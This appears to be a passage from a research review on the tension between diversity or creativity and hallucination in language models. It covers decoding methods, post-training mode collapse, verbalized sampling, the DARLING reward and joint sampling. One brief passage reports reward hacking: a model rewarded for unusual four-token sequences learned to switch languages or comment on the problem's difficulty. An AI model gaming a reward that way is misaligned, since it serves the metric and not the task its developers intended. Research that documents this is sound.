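They measured creativity on two benchmarks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and bans up to five programming techniques one after another. Its divergent score is the average share of techniques in a model's program that none of the human solutions used. Its convergent score is the share of programs that pass all the tests and avoid the banned techniques.

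On the other benchmark, CS4, the model revises a story written by GPT-4 to satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints. The convergent score multiplies coherence by the share of constraints satisfied. The divergent score multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences, so it is higher when the wording repeats less.

The table gives approximate changes in the divergent score relative to the same model without the method.

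| Benchmark and model | Chain-of-Verification | DoLa | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeoCoder, Llama 1B | up to +12.5% | −2.5% to −1% | −3% to +1.5% |
| NeoCoder, Llama 8B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | as low as −5% |
| NeoCoder, Qwen-Coder 7B | +2% to +4% | −1% to −0.5% | −0.5% to +1.5% |
| NeoCoder, Mistral 7B | −3% to +2% | −2.5% to +3% | −2.5% to +2.5% |
| CS4, Llama 1B | +5% to +8% | −8% | not tested |
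| CS4, Llama 8B | +5% to +8% | −3% to −2% | not tested |
| CS4, Mistral 7B | +2% | −3% to −2% | not tested |

For the 70-billion-parameter Llama on NeoCoder, DoLa lowered the score by 0.5–1% and retrieval raised it by at most 3%. None of the methods changed convergent scores much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the verification questions lead a model to consider alternatives to its first idea.

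### How much these changes show

Most of the changes are small, and they are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. For example, if techniques absent from the human solutions make up 8% of a program on average, a 12.5% gain raises that share only to 9%.

Each result is an average over three runs, which may be too few to detect such changes. Suppose the average share of new techniques is 10%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between programs. Over 199 problems and three runs, the standard error would be about 0.6 points, or 6% of the score. Using the same problems for each method would make comparisons somewhat more precise, but a change of 1% or 2% in one model could easily be due to chance. DoLa lowered the score in nearly every comparison, which is more persuasive evidence than any single change.

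The divergent scores are imperfect measures of creativity. A program that fails its tests can still get full credit on NeoCoder for unusual techniques. On CS4, a 6% gain requires only about 2% more distinct runs of words of each length, and part of the wording comes from GPT-4's original story. Tan and colleagues found that counts of distinct runs are a poor guide to breadth of ideas. Their semantic entropy measure agreed moderately with human judgements (Cohen's kappa of 0.56), while the share of distinct two-word runs agreed less well (0.34).

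A more basic limitation is that Banerjee and colleagues reported creativity on these tasks but not hallucination. A method that reduced errors on factual questions may not have reduced them in programs, and it isn't clear what would count as a factual error in an invented story. The results show how three methods affected variety, but not how much variety is lost for a given reduction in hallucination.

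Even on factual questions, methods like these may achieve little. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 95%. On Llama 3 8B, DoLa removed 8.3% of them. A simpler form of self-correction than Chain-of-Verification removed 4.9%, but also spoiled almost a fifth of the correct answers.

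Each method also changes more than truthfulness. Chain-of-Verification gives the model extra passes over its answer, and Banerjee and colleagues didn't compare it with revision without checking. The retrieved tutorials didn't match programming problems written as short stories well, so more relevant tutorials might have a larger effect.

DoLa normally excludes any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, the same cutoff as min-p at 0.1. The runs it was compared with sampled from the full distribution at temperature 1. The cutoff alone could therefore have reduced variety, even if contrasting the layers had no effect.

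### Looking for creativity in the early layers

Banerjee and colleagues instead suspected that DoLa removes something creative when it subtracts an early layer. To test this, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal signals. When the model had written about 40% of a program, the probes had to predict whether the finished program would use new techniques. The training programs were all correct and within the constraints, so the probes couldn't succeed just by recognising bad code.

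Signals from early layers predicted creativity better than signals from later ones. Banerjee and colleagues then altered DoLa to amplify the predictions of the five layers most predictive of creativity and suppress those of the five least predictive of it. This increased divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen-Coder without lowering convergent creativity.

The result suggests that variety can increase without reducing correctness, at least on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that the early layers produce creativity, because adding the predictions of any less certain layer might also make the output more varied. Amplifying randomly chosen layers would have been a useful control. The probes were also specific to a model, since those trained on Llama's programs did not improve Qwen-Coder.

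### Errors without any randomness

*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) attributes some hallucination to low-probability tokens, which are sampled more often at higher temperatures. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) tested the effect of temperature directly on Pythia-12B. As the temperature rose, the model repeated itself less, but it hallucinated more and stated fewer correct facts.

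However, models hallucinate even without random sampling. Huang and colleagues tested ten models on about 22,000 factual questions with greedy decoding, and the models got between 42% and 62% wrong. When Huang and colleagues resampled the post-trained models' confident errors at a temperature of 0.7, the models kept giving the same wrong answer in 68% of cases.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models can hallucinate with certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly, and that these errors were more common at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. A lower temperature makes repeated samples agree more often, so it probably made more of the existing errors look certain rather than creating new ones.

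Sampling can reduce errors when the most likely answer is wrong. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to a wrong answer, and 30% and 10% to two correct answers. Greedy decoding is wrong every time, sampling at $T=0.6$ is wrong 73% of the time, and sampling at $T=1$ is wrong 60% of the time. For this question, raising the temperature makes the model's answers both more varied and more accurate.

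Models still hallucinate under greedy decoding, so randomness can't be the only source of hallucination. But hallucination and creativity could still share a different source. A model also extrapolates beyond its training examples when it decodes greedily, and this extrapolation might produce both its errors and its new ideas.

### Scoring imagination and hallucination together

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, measured imagination and hallucination in the same answers. They gave 79 models the same 80 prompts from their benchmark, Whiteboard. Each prompt specifies what the model may invent and what it must not change. A program scores the answers for seven kinds of imagination and for the kinds of hallucination that each task is likely to cause.

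One prompt asks for a story about visitors who must leave a building with flickering lights and a broken compass. The fact sheet mentions raised cracks in the marble floor and a character who can tell left from right by touch. One model had her use the cracks as a map to the exit, a new idea that used only what the sheet provided. In another story, a model wrote that the weight of some lost coins identified the stall they came from, which nothing in the prompt supported.

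Tang and colleagues found that more imaginative models generally hallucinated less. They compared all seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, scoring each pair in three ways. Of the 189 correlations, 23 were statistically significant, and 22 of those were negative. These 22 cover nine of the 63 pairs, because many are the same pair scored in different ways. Imagination and hallucination scores were also negatively correlated on all 55 prompts whose scores varied enough to test.

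Part of the negative correlation between imagination and hallucination, which leads Tang and colleagues to call imagination an "antidote" to hallucination, comes from how they define imagination. Two of their three scoring methods multiply the imagination score by a measure of how well the answer respects the prompt, so a measure of 0.5 reduces a score of 0.8 to 0.4. An unsupported invention can therefore lower the imagination score and raise the hallucination score. The third method skips this multiplication and still gives six negative correlations, but they were less stable when Tang and colleagues removed one company's models at a time.

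Human ratings give much weaker support. Two people rated 6,640 answers for imagination and unsupported content. Their ratings agreed fairly well with Whiteboard's scores on each quality separately. Across models, however, the correlation between the two qualities was only −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure ran from −0.37 to +0.11, so there may be no relationship.

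General ability may explain much of the overall negative correlation between imagination and hallucination, because a capable model can both find better ideas and follow the prompt more closely. When Tang and colleagues controlled for a rough measure of ability, that correlation shrank from −0.41 to −0.09. But all 22 negative correlations between particular kinds of imagination and hallucination remained after the same control.

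Tang and colleagues also reran 43 models at temperature 0, and the correlation strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72. The link between more imagination and less hallucination therefore doesn't depend on random sampling. But both correlations compare different models at one temperature, so they don't show how reducing a model's hallucinations affects its imagination. Running Whiteboard on each model with and without Chain-of-Verification would test that directly.

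## How post-training narrows answers, and attempts to widen them again

Chain-of-Verification and DoLa work on a trained model, but much of a model's reliability comes earlier, from post-training. Post-training often leads to mode collapse, in which a model gives much the same answer every time even though many others would be valid. In theory this is avoidable, because the answers that raters reject could serve as the invalid examples that make full breadth possible.

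### Why preference training concentrates answers

In a common form of preference training, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. This reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. Training then adjusts the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models drift apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The problem has an exact solution:

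$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the original model answers a prompt with one of two good jokes, a familiar one with probability 60% and a fresh one with probability 40%. If both have the same reward, the exponential factors cancel and the split stays at 60–40. If the familiar joke's reward is 0.2 higher and $\beta=0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and its probability becomes 92%. At $\beta=0.05$ it becomes 99%, so the trained model almost never tells the fresh joke, even though that joke may be only slightly worse.

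Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that familiar answers get small advantages like this because of the raters. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and Zhang and colleagues use the name typicality bias for the resulting preference for conventional text. They model it, leaving out noise, as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

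so that an answer's probability under the base model measures how conventional it is. Substituting this into the solution gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If the two jokes are equally good, only the exponent of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ matters. With $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 5. The familiar joke's odds then rise from 1.5 to $1.5^5 \approx 7.6$, or a probability of 88%. Sampling whole answers at a temperature of 0.2 would have the same effect.

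To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and were rated equally correct, but raters tended to find the one with the higher base-model probability more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

These estimates are good evidence that the effect exists, but they don't determine the exponent's value, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity, and if clearer answers tend to be more probable, part of the measured bias is sound judgement about quality.

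Language models used as judges have a similar bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that they appear to favor their own writing because they favor text that is easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Most of the creative-writing quality scores in the studies below come from such judges, which may mark unusual answers down.

### The stages at which diversity falls

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the loss of diversity through the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers published a copy after every training stage. It samples 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measures the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers. Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse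 answers without a separate reward model), then reinforcement learning. A third line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Example answers | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

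Think lost most of its diversity when it trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by only two other models, so DPO had little left to remove. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and trained on examples from more sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of what had been restored. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data affect the stage at which diversity falls. We can't tell from this comparison how much the number of sources matters, because the two sets of examples also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning.

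Zhang and colleagues found that diversity also fell sharply at both stages in another family, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models. On their scale, the diversity of poems was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO.

Some narrowing has other sources. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the markers a chat program puts around each turn of a conversation also make open-ended answers more alike, even at high temperatures. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo models with their training data. Given the first three to five tokens of a passage, the models wrote continuations that varied less than the original ones, even with plain sampling. Those continuations were only two to four tokens long. In longer texts, Cao and colleagues had found that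 base models became too random as errors accumulated.

### Fewer errors or fewer good answers

A fall in diversity is harmless if all the missing answers were wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both among all the answers and among the correct ones only. Among correct answers, 83% of the fall remained for instructions with checkable constraints, 57–64% for maths, 38% for one set of programming problems and less than 10% for another.

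On the GSM8K maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and Think 93%. But when each model gave 16 answers per problem, at least one was correct on 94–97% of the problems for every model. Post-training mostly raised the chance that any given answer was right, which helps someone who reads only one.

Because the answers are more alike, sampling repeatedly helps less. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's score on these problems by 24 points, but Think's by only 0.4. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's score, because that answer was often the misconception.

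The clearest comparison of base and post-trained models comes from story writing. Counting stories with similar meanings as partial duplicates, sixteen stories by the base model were equivalent to 6.9 distinct ones. The fully post-trained models, Think and Instruct, each scored about 2.6 on the same measure, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all the base model's diversity, but the judge preferred its stories only about half the time. All the models used a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1, so the loss of diversity is probably larger at recommended settings.

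These findings are compatible with the higher originality that Padmakumar and colleagues measured in OLMo after post-training, because originality doesn't depend on how much a model's answers resemble one another. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model continued "Without a goodbye," three times, and each story began with a woman called Elara vanishing and leaving her side of the bed cold. Each story could still count as original if most of its longer phrases appeared nowhere in the training data, but the three stories together give a reader only one idea.

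Answers can also differ in wording while repeating the same idea. On the story prompts, Think scored higher than the base model for variety of wording (0.80 versus 0.23) but lower for variety of meaning (0.20 versus 0.54). Padmakumar's measure of originality also relies on wording, so it would not detect this loss of variety in meaning.

### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to a prompt, so a user who asks for one joke gets the most typical joke. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user instead asks for something like five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, and a typical response to that request is a varied list. The method uses an ability that Jang and colleagues had noticed in instruction-tuned models, which can often describe a distribution that they can't sample from. For more variety, the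 user can ask for answers with stated probabilities below some limit, such as 10%.

They tested the method on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 answers per prompt, requesting five at a time. The answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as answers requested one at a time. On the Tulu model after DPO, the method raised the diversity of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

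People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, almost all of the gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems and stories, even though the program kept all five answers in these tests instead of using the probabilities to choose among them.

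The basic form of verbalized sampling lowered writing quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Two variants improved quality in the larger models. In one, the model reasons before answering, and in the other, it is asked for more groups of five responses in later turns. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 on two models, verbalized sampling gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on poems than single requests or plain lists.

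To check whether the added variety was useful, they had two models write 1,000 maths questions with each method, then trained smaller models on the questions. The smaller models' average accuracy on three maths tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with questions requested one at a time, and rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

Zhang and colleagues checked factual accuracy on 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". Verbalized sampling produced more of the correct answers than single requests did, and nearly everything it produced was correct. They also report no loss in tests of commonsense reasoning and safety.

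The 40 questions suit the method because each has many well-known answers. If a question has only one right answer, at least four answers in a list of five different ones must be wrong.

### Later tests of verbalized sampling

Other researchers have found smaller benefits. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers to a question. GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 92.8% of the valid ones with the plain request, but only 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. Most of this gap came from the position of the instructions. The original prompt puts them in the system message, which sets up a conversation, and the plain request covered only 76.3% when placed there. With both prompts in the user's message, the plain request covered 92.8% and verbalized sampling 87.2%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking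 for probabilities helped slightly in both positions. The probabilities themselves therefore seem to matter little on such questions.

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) tested models including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B on open-ended tasks. In its embedding-based comparisons, verbalized sampling always had the highest novelty but usually the lowest quality. The paper proposes a rival method, but its result for verbalized sampling fits Zhang's finding that smaller models lose more quality.

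A related technique is to show the model its earlier attempts and ask for something different. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) found that this did not reliably increase the range of useful answers in a batch. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased that range in 38 of 40 comparisons, although the quality of a single draw fell in 25 of those.

The most favourable independent result is for characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories from 20 models. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. They then had the models write stories with blanks for the names and used verbalized sampling to propose names, which cut repetition by 89%. Adding a program that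 counted the names used so far and favoured rarer ones brought the total reduction to 95%.

Lists of forbidden names worked badly because the models began to overuse other names instead, and used fewer than half as many real names as before. The running count helps because verbalized sampling carries no information from one request to the next. Each request can produce a varied list, but the next one may return the same five names.

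Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at inference time, when a user runs the model, can't fix the collapse on their own. They tested this by suppressing Think's written reasoning, and its answers became less accurate but generally no more varied. The verbalized sampling experiments suggest this conclusion is too strong, since a different prompt can get much more variety from the same trained model.

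Another approach is to switch between a base model and its post-trained version from token to token at inference time. Yang (2026) reports in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that this balances quality and diversity better than a single model does. The method requires access to both models, which users of commercial systems seldom have.

### Rewarding useful differences

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward so that training would not favour one answer so strongly. Their method, DARLING, draws several answers to each prompt. A classifier decides which of them mean the same thing, and the diversity of answer $y_i$ is the share of the other answers that differ from it. The reward multiplies this diversity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by the quality score:

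$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(x,y_i) = r(x,y_i) \times \mathrm{Div}(y_i)$$

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its diversity is 2/3, while the remaining jokes have a diversity of 1. If the two puns each have a quality score of 0.9 and the other jokes score 0.7 and 0.6, multiplying quality by diversity gives rewards of 0.6 for each pun and 0.7 and 0.6 for the others. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so it reinforces only the joke with a reward of 0.7, whereas a reward for quality alone would have reinforced both puns. An answer with a quality of zero still gets no reward, however unusual it is.

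Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts with this reward and compared them with models trained for quality alone with GRPO, the standard algorithm. Quality is the win rate on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o. The last column shows the number of answers with distinct meanings on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Training | Quality | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | None added | 31.9% | 5.28 |
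| Llama 8B | Quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Llama 8B | Quality only, no rescaling | 52.6% | 2.28 |
| Llama 8B | DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B | None added | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Llama 70B | Quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Llama 70B | DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING also had the best frontier when Li and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2.

The diversity reward accounts for only part of the improvement in quality. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences when the answers are almost equally good. DARLING omits this rescaling. On the smaller model, that change alone accounts for more than half of the gain in quality over standard GRPO. On a separate test of creative writing, omitting the rescaling raised the win rate from 61.1% to 68.1%, and the full DARLING method reached 68.8%. The gain in diversity does depend on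 the diversity reward. Some of that gain may reflect the choice of test, because Li and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human labels used to train NoveltyBench's classifier.

The maths results avoid this problem because a program checks the answers. On four sets of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING solved 26.9% in one attempt, compared with 23.4% for quality-only training. With 128 attempts per problem, DARLING reached 61.0% and quality-only training 53.4%. A likely reason is that trying more approaches during training helps the model find more that work.

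The effect of rewarding diversity depends on how diversity is defined. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-token sequences instead of differences in meaning, single-attempt accuracy in maths fell below that of quality-only training. The model had learned to earn the reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) changes the KL penalty instead of the reward. The penalty does two jobs, encouraging the model to spread its probability and keeping it close to answers that were likely before. If these have separate weights, $a$ for spread and $b$ for closeness, the typicality formula becomes

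$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{(b+\alpha)/a}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{a}\right)$$

Setting $a = b+\alpha$ cancels the effect of typicality bias and returns two equally good jokes to their original 60–40 split. But $a$ also divides the true reward, so poorer answers appear more often. With $b=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.4$, a true reward that is 0.2 lower now reduces an answer's relative probability by a factor of only $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, compared with 7.4 before. In experiments, this approach gave better trade-offs between quality and diversity than raising the temperature after ordinary DPO, but quality still fell once diversity was high enough.

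*PRISM* (2026) trains a model to produce different correct solutions on demand, which keeps its attempts varied during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

### Matching the variety of human answers

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, ask whether a model's answers vary as much as those of the people it is meant to represent. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a distribution $\pi$ it is

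$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

and $1/C$ is an effective number of answers. The collision ratio $R = C(q)/C(p)$ compares the model $q$ with the human population $p$. A ratio of 2 means that the model effectively offers half as many answers as people do, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than they are.

If people split 50–50 on a question and the model splits 80–20, their collision probabilities are 0.5 and 0.68, and the ratio is 1.36. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two probabilities has a limit:

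$$|C(p)-C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The proof compares pairs of model answers with pairs of human answers. The chance that a pair matches can't differ between the model and humans by more than the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Two independent draws have twice the divergence of one, so the gap is at most the square root of the divergence for a single answer. In the example, that divergence is 0.22, so the gap is at most 0.47; it is actually 0.18.

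Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence when it works, because its training loss is the divergence plus a constant that depends only on the human data. The fine-tuned model must therefore approach human diversity if it has enough data from the target population and is able to learn it.

Training on small samples can narrow a model's answers even when its errors have no consistent direction. Suppose people split 50–50 between two answers, and repeated training runs on small samples produce models that split 70–30 half the time and 30–70 the other half. The average across runs is still 50–50, but each model's collision probability (the chance that two of its answers match) is 0.58 instead of 0.5. A consistent bias towards rarer answers can outweigh this effect, so a small sample may also leave a model too varied.

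### Surveys and programs

Skobelev and colleagues tested the prediction on three large opinion surveys: the General Social Survey (GSS), the World Values Survey (WVS) and the American National Election Studies (ANES). They gave four small instruction-tuned models a question and a description of a demographic group, then compared the models' answer probabilities with real answers from that group. The table shows the median collision ratio before and after fine-tuning on survey answers.

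| Model | GSS, before | WVS, before | ANES, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 2.42 | 2.05 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 0.99–1.02 |

Beyond about 3,000 training examples, every median stayed within 10% of the human level. Smaller datasets sometimes moved results further from the human level. For example, Qwen3.5 2B started close to it on the GSS, but its ratio rose to 2.22 early in fine-tuning before it recovered.

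A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 80% of a group supports a policy and 80% of a model's answers oppose it, the collision probabilities match exactly. Skobelev and colleagues therefore measured the total variation distance between the people's answers and the model's. The median distance, which varied by model and survey, fell from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The median ratios stayed between 1.01 and 1.08 when the comparison included only people whose answers weren't used in training.

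They repeated the experiment on CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems. Whole programs are rarely identical, so they replaced exact matches with a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's structure into the other's. Before fine-tuning, the median ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios towards 1.

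The code experiment gives weaker evidence about useful diversity. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to parse as Python, so some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from wrong solutions. The theoretical limit is also not useful in practice here, because the divergence adds up over the hundreds of tokens in a program.

### Why matching is not maximising

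If 90% of a group answers yes to a survey question, a model that always answers yes has a ratio of 1.22, and one that answers yes and no equally often has a ratio of 0.61. The second model is as diverse as possible, but it misrepresents the group at least as badly as many collapsed models do. A researcher who uses models to simulate a population needs a ratio of 1.

People repeat themselves, so someone looking for ideas has little reason to settle for the variety found in human writing. For that person, a model that offered twenty good plots equally often would be more useful than one that reproduced each plot's popularity among human writers. DARLING pursues this goal by rewarding each answer for differing from the others, whereas supervised fine-tuning on human answers aims to match how often people give each answer. Zhang and colleagues use both goals, judging verbalized sampling in some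 tests by how many answers it covers and in others by how closely it matches the frequencies of a training corpus. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a stated context, and the choice between these goals is an example.

Neither maximising variety nor matching the variety of human answers is suitable for factual questions. When a model is asked for a person's birthday, maximising variety adds wrong dates. Matching human answers reproduces misconceptions as often as people hold them.

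## Drawing answers jointly and checking them afterwards

DARLING and fine-tuning on human answers change how likely a model is to give each answer, and verbalized sampling does the same through the prompt. A program can also make a batch more varied without changing any answer's probability, by coordinating draws that samplers normally make independently. This keeps the average quality of the answers the same but changes how errors are distributed across batches. Another option is to accept that many varied answers will be wrong and check them afterwards, which works very well or very badly depending on the check.

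### Evenly spaced points on a circle

Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, introduced a simple way to coordinate the draws. Each possible answer is represented by an arc of a circle, with a length proportional to its probability. Ordinary sampling picks a separate random point for each draw, so several points may fall on the same arc. Arithmetic sampling spaces $K$ points evenly around the circle, rotates them all by one random amount, and returns the answers they land on.

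The random rotation makes each point, considered alone, equally likely to land anywhere on the circle, so its chance of landing on a given arc equals the arc's length, as in an ordinary draw. Drawing the answers jointly therefore changes only the relationship between answers in a batch. Each answer keeps its marginal distribution, so the expected value of any average over single answers, such as validity, also stays the same.

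The program can find the right arc without listing every possible answer. It treats the circle as a line from 0 to 1 and picks one token at a time. Suppose a point is at 0.3, and the model's first-token probabilities are 0.4 for "New", 0.35 for "Texas" and 0.25 for "Ohio". "New" covers 0 to 0.4, so the program picks it. The point lies three quarters of the way along that range, so the program uses 0.75 as the position for the next token. If the next probabilities are 0.6 for "York", 0.2 for "Mexico" and 0.2 for "Jersey", the program picks "Mexico", which covers 0.6 to 0.8. In effect, "New Mexico" has an arc of length 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which is its usual probability.

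The draws share only the rotation, so separate computers can generate the answers at the same time. The method also works with any temperature or cutoff if the arcs represent the adjusted probabilities. Vilnis and colleagues put the points $1/(K+1)$ of a turn apart, which leaves one gap twice as wide as the others. Later versions and the examples below space the points evenly, $1/K$ of a turn apart.

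### The same errors in different batches

Suppose a user asks for three answers from a model that has three possible answers, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the last of which is wrong. With independent draws, an answer of probability $p$ appears in the batch with probability $1-(1-p)^3$. With joint draws, the points are a third of a turn apart, so the longest arc always contains at least one of them. Each of the two shorter arcs contains one point with probability $3p$ and never contains two.

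| | Independent draws | Joint draws |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of different answers | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Expected number of errors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one error | 49% | 60% |
| Chance of two or more errors | 10% | 0% |

Joint drawing preserves validity, since each answer is still right 80% of the time. The number of errors also varies less, because each batch contains either one error or none. But the chance of a batch with no errors falls from 51% to 40%. Independent draws produce more error-free batches because they sometimes put two or three errors in the same batch.

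Someone who needs all three answers to be right is therefore worse off with joint draws, while someone who takes the most common answer does about equally well either way. With joint draws, the wrong answer can't get two votes out of three, but three-way ties rise from 18% to 50% of batches. If a random pick settles ties, the user gets the wrong answer 17% of the time, compared with 16% for independent draws. However, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) found in *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models* that arithmetic sampling raised the accuracy of such votes on GSM8K by 3 to 5 percentage points. But if the most likely answer is wrong, evenly spaced draws make the vote wrong more consistently.

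Spacing draws evenly can reduce the share of batches without failures much more when batches are large. At 99% validity, a hundred independent draws contain at least one failure 63% of the time. If all the errors lie on one continuous arc, a hundred evenly spaced draws contain exactly one failure every time.

The position of the errors also matters. Suppose the wrong answer in the example were split into two, each with probability 0.1, on either side of the 0.3 answer. Joint draws would then give at least one error in 50% of batches and two errors in 10%, almost the same rates as independent draws.

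When Vilnis and colleagues tested the method on English–French translation, the average translation was about as good as with independent draws, as the theory requires. The best of ten translations scored 46.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, compared with 45.9 for independent draws. This gain is useful only if something can identify the best translation, and in this test a program did so by comparing the candidates with the human translation.

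### Reordering the vocabulary by meaning

Evenly spaced points can still land on different tokens that mean the same thing. In *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off*, Sato (2026) describes a small model that was asked to name a day of the year when most people call home. Its three jointly drawn answers began with "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween", because the two spellings of Christmas were far apart on the circle.

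Sato's method, DAST, rearranges the circle so that tokens with similar meanings are neighbours. It treats each token's embedding as a location and looks for a short round trip through all of them, as in the travelling salesman problem. This took between 21 seconds and four minutes for vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, and it only has to be done once per model. Reordering does not change the model's probabilities. After reordering, the answers in the example began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother".

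Sato tested DAST on ProtoQA, a set of questions that researchers had asked groups of people. When 100 people named something they usually do before leaving for work, 43 said "shower", 30 said "breakfast" and 7 said "lock door". A model that answers "shower" three times gets 43 points, while one that gives all three answers gets 80. Each reported score is the model's points divided by the highest total that three answers could get.

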